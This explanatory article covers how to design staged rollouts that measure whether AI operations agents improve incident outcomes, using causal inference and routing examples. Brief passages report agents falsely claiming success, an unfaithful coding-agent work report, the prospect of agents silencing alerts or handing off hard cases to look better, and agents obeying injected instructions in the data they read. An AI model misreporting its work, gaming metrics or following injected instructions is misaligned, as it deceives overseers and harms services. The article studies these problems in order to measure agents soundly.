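# Controlled rollouts for measuring the outcomes of AI agents' decisions

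## What it means to measure the effect of an AI agent in operation

A controlled rollout introduces an AI agent into real work in steps, with a comparison built in, so that the organisation can tell what the agent changed. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools. For example, it might query a database, read the result, run a test and then restart a server. Organisations usually hand over such work in a staged rollout, starting with a few cases or one team and adding more cases, users, teams or permissions at each step. The design of the rollout determines whether there is good reason to believe a claim that the agent made things better or worse.

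A decision is any choice the agent makes while it works. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that help to run online services, counts queries, tests, actions, escalations to a human and the choice to stop as decisions. An outcome is a result in the world that people care about, such as whether the service works again. A good decision may not lead to a good outcome, so experts who rate a decision, such as a diagnosis, as correct still don't know whether customers got their service back any sooner.

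The example used throughout is an invented company with 12 operations teams, and all its numbers are invented too. Each team keeps some of the company's online services running. When a service slows down or fails, monitoring software opens an incident and the team's on-call engineer investigates. The company tries an agent that diagnoses incidents and may restart software or roll it back to its previous version. The outcome the company cares about is whether an incident is resolved within an hour, with no new incident in the next day.

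The second half of that definition separates lasting fixes from temporary ones. Zhao and colleagues describe a payment-service release that keeps objects in a cache without limit, so memory fills up and checkout slows down. A restart may reduce the delay for a while and leave the fault in place, whereas a rollback removes it. An outcome measure that stopped at the first sign of recovery would count both as successes.

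### From offline test to wide use

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on systems that learn by trial and error, describes a typical path to deployment, and agents follow much the same one. It begins with offline evaluation, in which the agent diagnoses stored cases with known answers. Engineers then deliberately cause failures in a simulator and observe how the agent responds. Next, in replay, the agent works through records of past production. Replay includes the real mix of incidents but, as Zhao and colleagues note, still involves hindsight.

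After replay, the agent runs on live cases in shadow mode, in which software records its proposed actions but nobody carries them out. The organisation then runs a canary, trying the change on a small share of live work before widening it. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running reliable services, gives the example of a release that fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the overall error rate is just 1%. The team deploys the change fully once it has tested its monitoring and its means of undoing the change.

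This path developed as a way to avoid breaking things, so an organisation can pass every stage without measuring whether its agent improves outcomes.

### The treatment effect

For incident *i*, write Y_i(1) for the outcome if the agent handles it and Y_i(0) for the outcome if the on-call engineer handles it as before. Let 1 stand for success and 0 for failure. The treatment effect on that incident is

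Y_i(1) − Y_i(0).

It equals +1 if the agent rescues an incident that would otherwise have gone badly, −1 if the agent spoils one that would have gone well, and 0 if the result is the same either way. Averaged over *n* incidents, the effect is

τ = (1/n) Σ [Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)].

We can't observe both outcomes for the same incident, because once the agent has handled it, we can't see what the engineer would have achieved. Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, quote the statistician Paul Holland, who called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference".

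Comparing the same team before and after the agent arrives can confuse the agent's effect with other changes over time. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) illustrates the problem with a headache. Suppose I took no aspirin yesterday and my head hurt, and today I took one and it doesn't. That looks like both outcomes for one person, but yesterday's person and today's are separate cases. Each has one possible outcome with aspirin and one without, and we see only one of the two. Today's headache might have gone away without the aspirin. Similarly, if a team resolved 52% of its incidents in March and 61% in April, with the agent, April's incidents may have been easier. Google's engineers call before-and-after evaluation risky because time is among the largest sources of change in the figures they monitor, and even comparing a weekday with a weekend can mislead.

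So the company needs a comparison group of other cases, people or teams to show what would have happened without the agent. It also needs two assumptions that are easy to overlook in the notation. The first is that the outcome of an incident doesn't depend on who handles the other incidents, which fails if the agent rolls back a shared component and breaks a neighbouring team's service. The second is that "the agent handles it" always means the same thing, which fails if the supplier replaces the underlying model halfway through the month.

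### Confounding and random assignment

Most of the difficulty starts with choosing the comparison group. *A First Course in Causal Inference* uses well-known data on two treatments for kidney stones, open surgery and a small puncture. Surgery succeeded more often among patients with smaller stones (93% to 87%) and among those with larger stones (73% to 69%), but less often overall (78% to 83%). Its overall rate was lower because doctors used it on 77% of the patients with large stones, which were harder to treat, and on only 24% of those with small ones.

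This is confounding: a difference between the compared groups, other than the treatment, that also affects the outcome. With agents it will often run the other way, because cautious engineers give a new agent the easy work. Suppose the invented company lets its engineers choose, and 1,000 incidents later it counts successes:

| Incidents | Agent | On-call engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 320 of 400 (80%) | 85 of 100 (85%) |
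| Difficult | 30 of 100 (30%) | 140 of 400 (35%) |
| All | 350 of 500 (70%) | 225 of 500 (45%) |

The agent comes out 25 points ahead overall and 5 points behind on each kind of incident. If W = 1 marks the agent's incidents and E stands for an average, the overall difference splits into two parts:

E[Y | W=1] − E[Y | W=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | W=1] + { E[Y(0) | W=1] − E[Y(0) | W=0] }.

The term before the plus sign is the agent's effect on the incidents it handled. The term in braces is the difference in resolution rates that would have existed even if engineers had handled both groups. If the groups differ only in difficulty, engineers would have resolved 75% of the agent's incidents and 45% of their own, a difference of 30 points. The agent's effect is −5 points, and the two terms add up to the 25 points that would have gone into the presentation.

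Here the company could correct for the bias by comparing incidents of similar difficulty, because it had recorded difficulty. But engineers also choose on a hunch or because a graph looks odd, and an analysis cannot adjust for reasons nobody recorded. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver, 2026) argues that this problem is widespread among agents for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. Published figures typically come from production runs with no comparison against the same set-up with the model switched off, so they cannot show whether the agent helped or the incident was easy. In the paper's own data, a 19% gain at first appeared to come from letting the agent consult reports on past incidents, but it turned out to be selection bias. In a controlled test on deliberately injected faults, the pooled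 gain was 3.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero at that sample size.

Random assignment deals with recorded and unrecorded differences alike, because a coin flip has no connection with difficulty, hunches or odd graphs. The proof is short. Suppose the company draws N_t of its N incidents at random for the agent and leaves N_c to the engineers. Let W_i be 1 for an incident that goes to the agent and 0 otherwise, and let D_i = W_i − N_t/N. Athey and Imbens show that the difference between the two groups' average outcomes equals

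τ + (1/N) Σ D_i × [ (N/N_t) Y_i(1) + (N/N_c) Y_i(0) ].

The incidents' potential outcomes are fixed, and only D_i depends on the draw. Each D_i averages zero over all possible draws, so the sum does too, leaving τ.

A simulation in *A First Course in Causal Inference* has 500 imaginary patients and a treatment that harms them on average, with an effect of about −0.5. A "perfect doctor" who treats only the patients whom the treatment won't harm produces a difference of +2.17 in average outcomes between treated and untreated patients. A clueless doctor who flips a coin produces a difference of −0.55. The perfect doctor is better for the patients, but reading the +2.17 as the treatment's average effect gets the sign wrong.

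Random assignment makes the two groups comparable only on average. Any single split can be unlucky, and the risk shrinks only as cases accumulate. If the company had split its 1,000 incidents evenly at random, it would have expected about 55% success for the agent and 60% for the engineers. A measured gap of exactly 5 points would then have a 95% confidence interval from roughly −11 to +1. With a 5% canary, the agent would have handled only 50 incidents, and the margin of error would grow to about 14 points either way. A sample that size is large enough to catch an agent that wrecks services but far too small to detect a modest improvement.

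Athey and Imbens argue that randomised experiments deserve a special rank because control over assignment eliminates selection bias in the comparison. Some economists disagree, and Athey and Imbens cite one of them, Angus Deaton, who wrote that experiments cannot automatically trump other evidence. They accept that a result from one setting needn't hold in another, but add that this is just as true of studies without randomisation.

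### Why shadow mode leaves the outcome blank

Shadow mode records the agent's choice alongside the engineer's for every live incident. This avoids risk because the agent's choices are not carried out, but it also means that shadow mode does not measure their effects. Microsoft's *Shadow Testing*, a page of its engineering playbook, describes the ordinary software version. Engineers copy live traffic to the new system, collect its responses without returning them to users, and compare them with the current system's. This works well for a service that looks up prices, because the response is the product, but a company testing an agent wants to know what happens as a result of the agent's actions.

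Suppose checkout slows down at 14:00. At 14:04 the shadow agent proposes rolling back the latest payment release, but nobody does it. At 14:20 the engineer restarts the service, it recovers, and the next day passes without incident. The company can record this successful outcome of the restart, Y(0), but it doesn't know what would have happened after the rollback, Y(1). Y(1) is missing for every other incident in shadow mode too, so collecting more incidents doesn't help measure the agent's effect.

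Shadow mode also distorts the agent's later steps. If the agent chooses a rollback but someone else restarts the service instead, the agent next reads measurements from the restarted service rather than a rolled-back one. After the first disagreement, the record no longer shows how the agent would have handled the incident.

How often an agent and an engineer agree is a poor measure of the agent's effect. When the agent proposes the same action as the engineer at about the same time, the engineer's outcome is a reasonable estimate of the agent's. But the agent would have changed little in those incidents. Most of its benefit or harm would come from incidents where its action or timing differs from the engineer's, and there the outcome of the agent's proposal is unknown.

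Medicine has the same stage, called silent deployment or a silent trial, and writers there make the same distinction. According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of software that reads tissue samples, silent deployment can assess diagnostic performance on incoming cases, technical reliability and delay. It cannot directly establish that pathologists have less work or report sooner. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* warns against treating the label "prospective" as evidence of benefit when the system only ran alongside care. *AI as an intervention* is slightly more optimistic and suggests measuring a more immediate result that correlates with the outcome of interest. For the company, that might be whether the agent's diagnosis matched the cause established afterwards. The company could screen out bad agents this way without letting them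 act, but it would still have to let an agent act on some incidents to find out whether better diagnoses bring faster recovery.

### How much outcome evidence exists

Zhao and colleagues grade the evidence for AI systems in service operations by the setting in which somebody tested them:

| Grade | Setting | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A concept or untested proposal | The design is feasible |
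| E1 | A benchmark, including deliberately injected faults | Accuracy relative to other methods, but not behaviour under natural failures |
| E2 | Replay of past production incidents | Performance on a realistic mix of cases, with hindsight |
| E3 | Deployment, a shadow workflow or a user study | People use the system, but not that outcomes improved |
| E4 | A forward-looking canary or production comparison that measures recovery and harm | An effect on outcomes |

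A grade applies only to the component that was evaluated. RCACopilot, a Microsoft system for finding the causes of cloud incidents, has a data collector running in production, but that does not raise the grade of its language-model diagnosis, which was tested offline.

Zhao and colleagues then audited 22 systems that use language models. Seven reach at most grade E1, three E2 and twelve E3; none reaches E4. Most of the 22 only advise engineers or investigate without changing anything, but two may act on a service by themselves, within set limits. The evidence for one of these, Nissist, is a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, and the evidence for the other, STRATUS, comes from interactive benchmarks. The evidence is thinnest for the agents that can do the most because, according to Zhao and colleagues, testing an action in production exposes the service to the very error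 that the test is meant to measure. The only E4 result they found is for Narya, a system that acts before cloud machines fail and predates language-model agents.

E4 is a looser standard than it sounds, because it requires a comparison in production but not random assignment. The invented company's table, with its flattering 25 points, could qualify if someone had planned the comparison in advance and counted the harm.

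Zhao and colleagues call their corpus curated, so the 22 systems aren't a random sample either. They searched computing libraries, conference proceedings and preprints up to August 2026, followed citations in both directions, and kept papers with a reproducible method or a sufficiently specified industrial system, excluding pure marketing. They audited only systems with an evaluated task from which they could identify both the stage of incident handling and the authority the system exercised. The finding of none out of 22 is therefore good evidence of what researchers publish but weak evidence of what companies know, since a firm that ran a careful randomised rollout and kept the result private would not appear in the corpus.

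*Diviner* (2026), which also appeared after the search closed, describes an agent that investigates faults in large-scale infrastructure. It reports that the effort before mitigation was about 15% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.0 to 18.1%, and labels the difference "observed". That label is appropriate because the interval accounts only for chance variation and would be just as narrow if the agent's incidents had been easier.

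The audit covers only agents that work on running services, so it excludes general coding agents. Controlled evidence also exists outside that scope. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service that compared treated workers with a control group. Service became faster but its quality fell in the chats that the AI was eligible to handle.

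## Specifying the agent, its permissions and the outcome

Before the company can compare its agent with its engineers, it has to write down everything that makes up the treatment: the model, its instructions, tools and permissions, any memory of earlier incidents, and the nearby engineer who can stop it. Because the model is only one part of the treatment, a measured effect is the effect of the whole combination as it ran.

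### What belongs to the bundle

Coding benchmarks give some idea of how much an agent's performance depends on parts other than the model. The software around a model, called its harness or scaffold, assembles the prompt, runs the tools and decides when to stop. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro under a standardised harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, its developer's own harness. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, reports that Claude Opus 4.6's scores on a set of command-line tasks varied by 20 points or more across harnesses.

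Other data suggest a smaller role for the harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes 32% of the variance in success to the task, 2.7% to the model and 0.3% to the harness. The harness mostly affected token use. One model used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under one harness and 2.6 million under another. Still, for a yes-or-no outcome with success near 50%, 0.3% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points between harnesses (√(0.003 × 0.25)), so two harnesses could easily differ by the 5 points that the company is trying to detect.

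A harness can also change which tasks an agent solves without changing its overall score, as *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found. The paper recommends testing a model under several harnesses, but treating the harness as part of the system when evaluating a deployed system. The second recommendation applies to the company because it is evaluating a deployed system.

Less prominent parts of the setup, such as the version of the client program, can matter just as much. *AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications* (Hong, 2026), a draft from the product's maker, describes software that assigns work and permissions to agents. One version of its client program completed a simple read of a computer inventory and returned eight assets. A later version recorded a model error and produced no receipt. Another stopped before the model started because a shared profile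 lacked the path to a credential. The next version fixed that and returned eight assets again.

The company needs to record more than the model's name. Zhao and colleagues list versions, prompts, tool definitions, permissions and snapshots of the agent's knowledge, among other things. Hong adds that a configuration file shows only which model was requested, and that establishing which model answered requires evidence from the run.

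*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends pinning the model version, which means using one version for the whole study so that the supplier can't switch versions without notice. Its 33 guidelines are for trials that randomly give some people access to AI and measure how those people perform. Nobody has yet tested whether following them improves studies. They fit the company's case reasonably well, but they need some adapting for incidents that an agent handles.

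The guidelines criticise earlier reporting standards for giving no guidance on documenting user instructions, the degree of autonomy, or how people changed and accepted the AI's output. But none of the 33 guidelines is specifically about autonomy, so the company has to add its own entry stating who may approve an action, how long they have, and what the agent does if nobody answers.

The guidelines also warn against bundling AI with other changes, such as a better interface or extra training. A company can still treat the whole bundle as the treatment, but a useful rule is to leave out any change it could adopt without the agent. For example, the company may build an up-to-date map of which services depend on which because the agent needs one. Engineers could use that map too, so the comparison group should also have it; otherwise, the agent's measured effect would include the benefit of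 the map.

### Recommending a restart and restarting are different treatments

An agent's privilege scope is the set of actions, data and targets that it may use without a new human decision. Zhao and colleagues sort systems into five levels of authority by the strongest thing they do without such a decision. The examples here are the invented company's:

| Level | What the system may do | Example | What people still do |
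|---|---|---|---|
| L0: offline analytic | Score or rank data that someone supplies | Rank the services most likely to be at fault | Interpret the ranking and act |
| L1: copilot | Retrieve, explain and recommend | Recommend restarting checkout | Choose the evidence and carry out every action |
| L2: read-only investigator | Choose its own queries | Search logs until it reaches a diagnosis | Approve the conclusion and make every change |
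| L3: supervised operator | Carry out a limited action that a person has approved | Restart checkout after the engineer agrees | Authorise each change |
| L4: bounded closed loop | Detect, investigate and carry out pre-approved, reversible actions | Restart any service on a list without asking | Set the limits and review exceptions |

A larger model or a more fluent explanation doesn't raise a system's level. Of the 22 systems in the survey's audit, 14 were at L1, six at L2, none at L3 and two at L4. The audit therefore provides no evidence about L3, which would be the cautious next step for a company whose agent already investigates.

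An agent's permission level can change the outcome even when the model and its diagnoses stay the same. Suppose the agent chooses to restart a service in 100 incidents, and a restart is the right move in 80 of them. If it may restart the service itself, it makes 80 right restarts and 20 wrong ones, each within a minute. If it may only recommend a restart, the engineer rejects 15 of the 20 wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 5 of the 80 right ones, which leaves 75 right restarts and 5 wrong ones. But the engineer takes 12 minutes over each decision, a fifth of the hour that the company allows for fixing an incident.

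The possible harms also differ. A wrong restart can cut off customers in the middle of a payment and wipe the memory contents that would have revealed the fault. A wrong recommendation may lead the engineer to waste time checking it or to accept it because it sounds convincing. Zhao and colleagues call the latter automation bias and suggest looking for unusually short review times. A good result from the recommending stage can't be assumed to hold in the restarting stage, because it depended partly on the engineer's judgement.

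The levels are too coarse to be a full specification. Nissist and STRATUS are both L4 systems, but they work within different limits. Nissist carries out the actions that its software supports and hands the rest to engineers, while STRATUS relies on being able to undo its changes. The company should list each permitted action and service, along with any limits on how often the agent may use them. It should also record which permissions the agent actually used. If the agent had permission to roll back releases for three months but never did, the trial provides almost no evidence of how well it does so.

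### More tools can help, hurt or do nothing

*PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that giving an agent more tools lowered success in a small number of scenarios, because the agent had more options to choose from. The paper doesn't report how often this happened or how large the drop was. Its method for trimming agents' permissions uses an assumption similar to the idea that an agent with more tools will do at least as well as one with fewer, since it can ignore those it doesn't need. The method smooths away the cases that violate this assumption.

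Their basic measure is an experiment on permissions. For a task τ, a tool t and a set S of other available tools, they define the tool's necessity as

N(t | τ, S) = Pr(success | S and t available) − Pr(success | S available, t removed).

They could measure both terms directly because they used simulated environments and reset them before every run. One agent, an operations assistant with 47 tools, had to find a failed release in the logs and file a bug report. Removing the tool for reading cloud files cut its success rate from 93% to 5%. Removing the command line made no detectable difference, although the agent had used it to search the logs in 31% of runs with full access. Without it, the agent read a copy of the logs elsewhere. So the company can't tell from usage counts alone which permissions the agent needs.

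Across three benchmarks with 325 tasks, agents succeeded 79.4% of the time with every tool and 78.2% of the time with an average of 9.9 tools instead of 45.7. The difference was not statistically significant, so a company that tracked only success would have seen almost no effect from removing tools. But in tests where an attacker had hidden instructions in the data that the agent read, agents with every tool carried out at least one high-risk action in 58.2% of cases, compared with 6.1% for agents with the smaller set.

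These results come from simulations with models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far less capable than those of 2026. Luo and colleagues note that the tools in their simulations return a narrower range of results than tools in production. A newer model may handle a long list of tools better, so the company would have to measure the effect of each permission on its own agent.

### Widening one thing at a time

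Suppose the agent may recommend restarts in April and receives 5% of incidents. In May it may carry them out and receives 25%. Its effect compared with the engineers was +1 point in April and is −4 in May. Write τ(a, s) for the effect with authority *a* and share *s*. The change of −5 points is

τ(restart, 25%) − τ(recommend, 5%) = [τ(restart, 25%) − τ(recommend, 25%)] + [τ(recommend, 25%) − τ(recommend, 5%)].

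The first bracket is the effect of the new permission and the second is the effect of the larger share. Both contain τ(recommend, 25%), the effect of a combination that the company never ran. The permission may have caused a 5-point drop and the share no change, or the permission may have caused a 3-point gain and the share an 8-point drop. No amount of extra data from May would distinguish these two cases.

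A larger share can matter by itself. It may bring in kinds of incidents that the agent hadn't seen, or leave engineers with more recommendations than they can check properly. After shadow mode, the company could instead proceed like this:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Share of incidents | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommend a restart | 5% | Starting point |
| 2 | Recommend a restart | 25% | Share |
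| 3 | Restart after approval | 25% | Authority |
| 4 | Restart without asking | 25% | Authority |
| 5 | Restart without asking | 50% | Share |
| 6 | Restart or roll back without asking | 50% | Permitted actions |

Giving the agent a new permission on a quarter of all incidents at once may be too risky. At stage 3, when the agent handles 25% of incidents, the company could grant the permission on a randomly chosen fifth of them, or 5% of all incidents, and have the agent only make recommendations on the rest. Both versions would run in the same weeks. Zhao and colleagues advise starting with an action that is frequent, reversible and automatically testable. A restart is frequent and automatically testable but only partly reversible, because it erases whatever was in memory.

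This sequence is slow. If each stage compares 500 of the agent's incidents with 500 of the engineers', the margin of error is about 6 percentage points on each stage's effect and about 9 on the difference between two stages' effects. A company that only wants to know whether the final set-up beats its engineers can test that set-up against them directly. It will learn the overall effect, but if the result is bad, it won't know whether to withdraw the permission or reduce the share.

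Comparing two agents requires the same care. Hong compared AZOWL AgentOps with an application built on LangGraph, a toolkit for agents, in four laboratory pilots with 14 pairs of runs. Both systems received the same invented business inputs, had to produce the same effects, and wrote only to a mock service. When a delivery address changed after approval, both correctly sent nothing. But there was only one run per condition and set-up, and a single run without a failure is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 95%.

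Keeping permissions equal was harder than keeping inputs equal. When Hong removed the permission to create work, AZOWL also lost access to the previously chosen recipient for ordinary conversation, while the LangGraph application kept it. Hong proposes that a later comparison in real deployments give both set-ups the same work and scope, and name in advance the program that will carry out the work.

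### Measuring the outcome without asking the agent

Agents often report success when they have failed, so the time at which the agent marks an incident as resolved is a poor measure of whether it was resolved within the hour. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with the actual state of the system on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps. Among agents that explicitly signalled completion, 75.8% of failures came with a false claim of success. The problem was worse on easier tasks, where agents said they were finished after very little exploration.

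Sometimes the agent does change something, but the change doesn't achieve what the user wanted. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything, but the page's search functions still requested 100. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues point out that a successful response to a command doesn't show that the service has recovered.

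So the company should measure recovery from the customer's side, perhaps with a program that makes a test purchase every minute. It should measure the engineers' incidents the same way, because engineers may close an incident long after fixing it and look slower than they are. If the agent may silence alerts or change the thresholds that trigger them, it can reduce the number of new incidents without improving any service. The company has to either withhold those permissions or measure the outcome with a system that the agent can't change.

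The company should also choose one primary outcome and record it in writing before anyone sees the outcome data. The 2026 trial guidelines call for this because researchers with many outcomes are tempted to report the favorable ones. If an agent changes none of 12 independent outcomes, there is still a 46% chance that at least one looks significant at the usual 5% level.

### Counting the incidents that the agent avoids

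An agent that may hand difficult incidents to an engineer can raise its success rate by handing over more of them. Suppose the company gives 400 eligible incidents to each of two versions of its agent, and the two groups are equally difficult:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible incidents | 400 | 400 |
| Incidents the agent attempted | 320 | 200 |
| Successes by the agent | 224 | 160 |
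| Incidents handed to engineers | 80 | 200 |
| Successes by engineers after handover | 32 | 80 |
| Success among attempted incidents | 70% | 80% |
| Success among eligible incidents | 64% | 60% |

The second version attempts 120 fewer incidents than the first, which succeeded in 64 incidents of that kind. The second version spends 15 minutes on each before giving up, so the engineers start late and succeed in only 48. The company has 16 fewer successes, even though the agent's own record improves by 10 points.

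The handed-over incidents belong in the count because the handover is part of the bundle. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting both attempted and eligible cases for this reason. The company also has to define eligibility by facts known when the incident opens, such as which service raised the alert. If an incident could become ineligible because the agent had trouble with it, the count would again leave out cases the agent couldn't handle.

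Measurement failures need similar treatment. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two of the harnesses gave the agent a different version of a program than the grader used, and in 13 trials the grader crashed after the agent had rebuilt a component. Missing results like these can be more common in one group than in the other, so dropping them can bias the comparison. Hong instead reports a range, counting every unknown result first as a failure and then as a success. With 240 known successes and 20 unknown results among 400 incidents, the success rate is between 60% and 65%, a range as wide as the effect the company is looking for.

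### How long to keep watching

A one-day follow-up misses faults that take longer to return. If a memory leak takes 30 hours to fill the memory again after a restart, a three-day window would catch it. The company can look up how long faults took to return after past temporary fixes and choose a window long enough to catch most of them.

A longer window can shrink the measured gap in success rates between the two groups, so the company would need more incidents to detect it. Suppose each service has a 10% chance per day of a new incident unrelated to the first, regardless of who handled the first. These new incidents turn successes into failures in both groups, so a true gap of 5 percentage points shrinks to 4.5 points with a one-day window and to 3.6 with a three-day window.

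Some harms appear outside the incident or much later. A restart may overload a neighbouring service, so the company should also count new incidents on the services that depend on the restarted one. Engineers who rarely diagnose faults may get worse at it, and this might not show until the agent is unavailable months later. The trial guidelines recommend listing such harms in advance, measuring them the same way in both groups, and reporting all of them whether or not the difference is statistically significant.

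### Writing the claim

The guidelines offer a template for stating a result: the population and task, what the researchers assigned, the size of the effect with its confidence interval, the outcome, the comparison, the period, and the limits beyond which the claim needs more evidence. The template assumes a human outcome, for which the company would substitute recovery of the service. Its claim might read:

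> The rollout compared assigning incidents to agent version 3 with leaving them to on-call engineers working as before. It covered incidents on listed services between April and June. Assignment to the agent changed the share of incidents resolved within an hour, with no new incident in the next day, by −5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −11 to +1). The agent used a pinned model, could read all monitoring data and could restart one listed service at a time without approval. An engineer could stop it at any moment. The agent's effect is unknown if it has permission to roll back releases, uses another model or works without an engineer on call.

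## Rules that decide which cases the agent handles

A company that gives its agent only some of its incidents needs a routing rule to determine whether the agent or someone else handles each case. Routing rules are one part of the company's gating policy, the written rules that control the agent's exposure to real work. The other part is the promotion rules, which set out when the company widens, pauses or reverses the rollout.

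Many rules route cases by type. The agent might get slow web pages while engineers keep database failures. A company can also route by risk class, so that anything involving payments stays with people, or by confidence, so that the agent acts only when it rates its diagnosis as at least 80% likely to be right. These rules are sensible ways to protect customers, but type, risk and confidence are all related to how hard an incident is to resolve, so routing by any of them confounds the comparison between the agent and the engineers. Confidence is especially awkward because the better the score predicts success, the less comparable the agent's cases are to the engineers' cases.

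### How routing distorts the comparison

Suppose the invented company labels each incident as simple or complex when it opens. Its rule sends simple incidents to the agent and complex ones to engineers, but engineers may override the rule in either direction. After 1,000 incidents, the company counts successes:

| Incidents | Agent | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 528 of 600 (88%) | 92 of 100 (92%) |
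| Complex | 20 of 50 (40%) | 125 of 250 (50%) |
| All | 548 of 650 (84.3%) | 217 of 350 (62.0%) |

The overall figures mislead again: the agent is 22.3 points ahead, but 4 points behind on simple incidents and 10 points behind on complex ones. For a fairer comparison, the company can apply both sets of success rates to the full mix of 700 simple and 300 complex incidents:

Agent: 0.7 × 88% + 0.3 × 40% = 73.6%

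Engineers: 0.7 × 92% + 0.3 × 50% = 79.4%

On that mix, the agent is 5.8 points worse.

The agent's effect depends on the mix of incidents. On the 650 incidents the agent handled, its success rate was 4.5 points lower than engineers' would have been, a loss of 29 successes. On the 350 that engineers handled, the agent's rate would have been 8.3 points lower than theirs, a loss of another 29. The first figure matters if the company is deciding whether to withdraw the agent, and the second if it is deciding whether to hand over the remaining incidents.

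These calculations assume that incidents in the same class are equally hard, but the overrides make that doubtful. If engineers kept the 100 simple incidents that looked odd, those were probably harder than the other 600, which would make the agent's true deficit on simple incidents more than 4 points.

Coding agents also receive different mixes of work. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) examines pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that its maintainers accept or reject. Maintainers accepted 82% of documentation changes but only 66% of fixes. Fixes made up 41.6% of GitHub Copilot's requests, the largest share of any agent compared. Within each type of task, only 6 of 64 differences between pairs of agents passed the paper's strict test of significance. But splitting the data by task makes each comparison less precise, so the other 58 results don't show that the agents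 are equally good.

Without the overrides, engineers would have handled no simple incidents and the agent would have handled no complex ones, so the company would have had no success rates to reweight for those cases.

### Choosing at random among eligible cases

A routing rule is much more useful for measurement if it is pre-declared, meaning that the company fixes it in writing in advance, as it does with the primary outcome. For each incident, the company should also log the version of the rule, the facts the rule used, the incident's chance of going to the agent, the resulting assignment, and who ended up handling the incident, which can differ from the assignment because of overrides.

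The company can use such a rule to decide which incidents are eligible for the agent, then assign the eligible ones at random. For example, it might keep all payment incidents with engineers and flip a coin to decide whether the agent or an engineer handles each of the others. Random assignment removes confounding among the eligible incidents, whatever the eligibility rule, but the result applies only to those incidents. If the company had made complex incidents ineligible, it could have learned that the agent was 4 points worse on simple ones, but not how the agent compared with engineers on complex ones.

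The agent's confidence can also determine which incidents are eligible, but the agent must then diagnose every incident before random assignment. The company must also hide those diagnoses from engineers in the comparison group, who would otherwise have the agent's help.

### Known probabilities and rules that nobody has tried

The chance of going to the agent doesn't have to be the same for every incident. Suppose the company randomly sends 75% of simple incidents and 20% of complex ones to the agent, and the next 1,000 incidents turn out like this:

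| Incidents | Chance of going to the agent | Agent's successes | Engineers' successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 simple | 75% | 462 of 525 | 161 of 175 |
| 300 complex | 20% | 24 of 60 | 120 of 240 |

From these records, the company can estimate how well a different routing rule would have worked. The usual method is inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to outcomes that followed an unlikely assignment. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, give the formula, which in the company's case is

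V = (1/N) Σ [ π_new(A_i | X_i) / π_old(A_i | X_i) ] × Y_i.

Here A_i is the handler of incident *i*, X_i is what the company knew when the incident opened, and Y_i is the incident's outcome, 1 or 0 as before. π_old is the probability of that handler under the rule that ran, and π_new is its probability under the rule the company wants to evaluate.

One untried rule would send every simple incident to the agent and every complex one to engineers. Each of the agent's 462 successes on simple incidents counts as 1/0.75 successes, for a total of 616. Each of the engineers' 120 successes on complex incidents counts as 1/0.8 successes, for a total of 150. Incidents that the new rule would have assigned differently get a weight of zero. The estimated success rate is 766 in 1,000, or 76.6%.

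The same arithmetic gives 73.6% for sending every case to the agent (462/0.75 + 24/0.2 = 736) and 79.4% for sending every case to engineers (161/0.25 + 120/0.8 = 794). So in this example, the best rule is to send every case to engineers.

The weighting works because an incident with probability *p* of going to the agent adds its outcome Y(1), multiplied by 1/*p*, to the agent's total if it goes there and adds nothing otherwise. Its average contribution is therefore *p* × Y(1)/*p* = Y(1). As with a coin flip, this is true whether or not anyone recorded how hard the incident was.

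The method fails when a probability is zero. If complex incidents had no chance of going to the agent, the company would have no agent outcomes to weight for them. The formula would then give 616 successes in 1,000 for the rule of sending everything to the agent, as if the agent had failed on every complex incident. An analyst who didn't check the probabilities could easily mistake that 61.6% for a real estimate.

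Very small probabilities cause a different problem, because the estimate then depends on only a few cases. If each of the 300 complex incidents had a 1% chance of going to the agent, about 3 would, and each success among them would count 100 times. If the agent succeeded on none, one, two or all three, the estimate would be 61.6%, 71.6%, 81.6% or 91.6%, while the true figure is 73.6%. Analysts can cap the largest weights to reduce these swings, but this introduces some bias.

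Choosing good probabilities can matter more than collecting more data. Douglas and colleagues simulated a recommendation system with 10,000 possible items and evaluated a rule that would choose among the 10 best. A thousand observations from a logging rule that concentrated on 10 promising items gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 from one that chose evenly among all 10,000. The company has much less to gain from choosing the probabilities well because it has only two options, but it should still give the agent a reasonable chance of handling any case that a future rule might assign to it. If the company has no idea which rule it will want to evaluate or how well each option works, an even split minimises the worst-case error.

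Even when the probabilities are known, one incident's outcome must not depend on who handles the others. Douglas and colleagues also assume that the mix of cases stays the same. A new rule might overload engineers by sending them many more of the complex incidents, and records from the old rule wouldn't show this.

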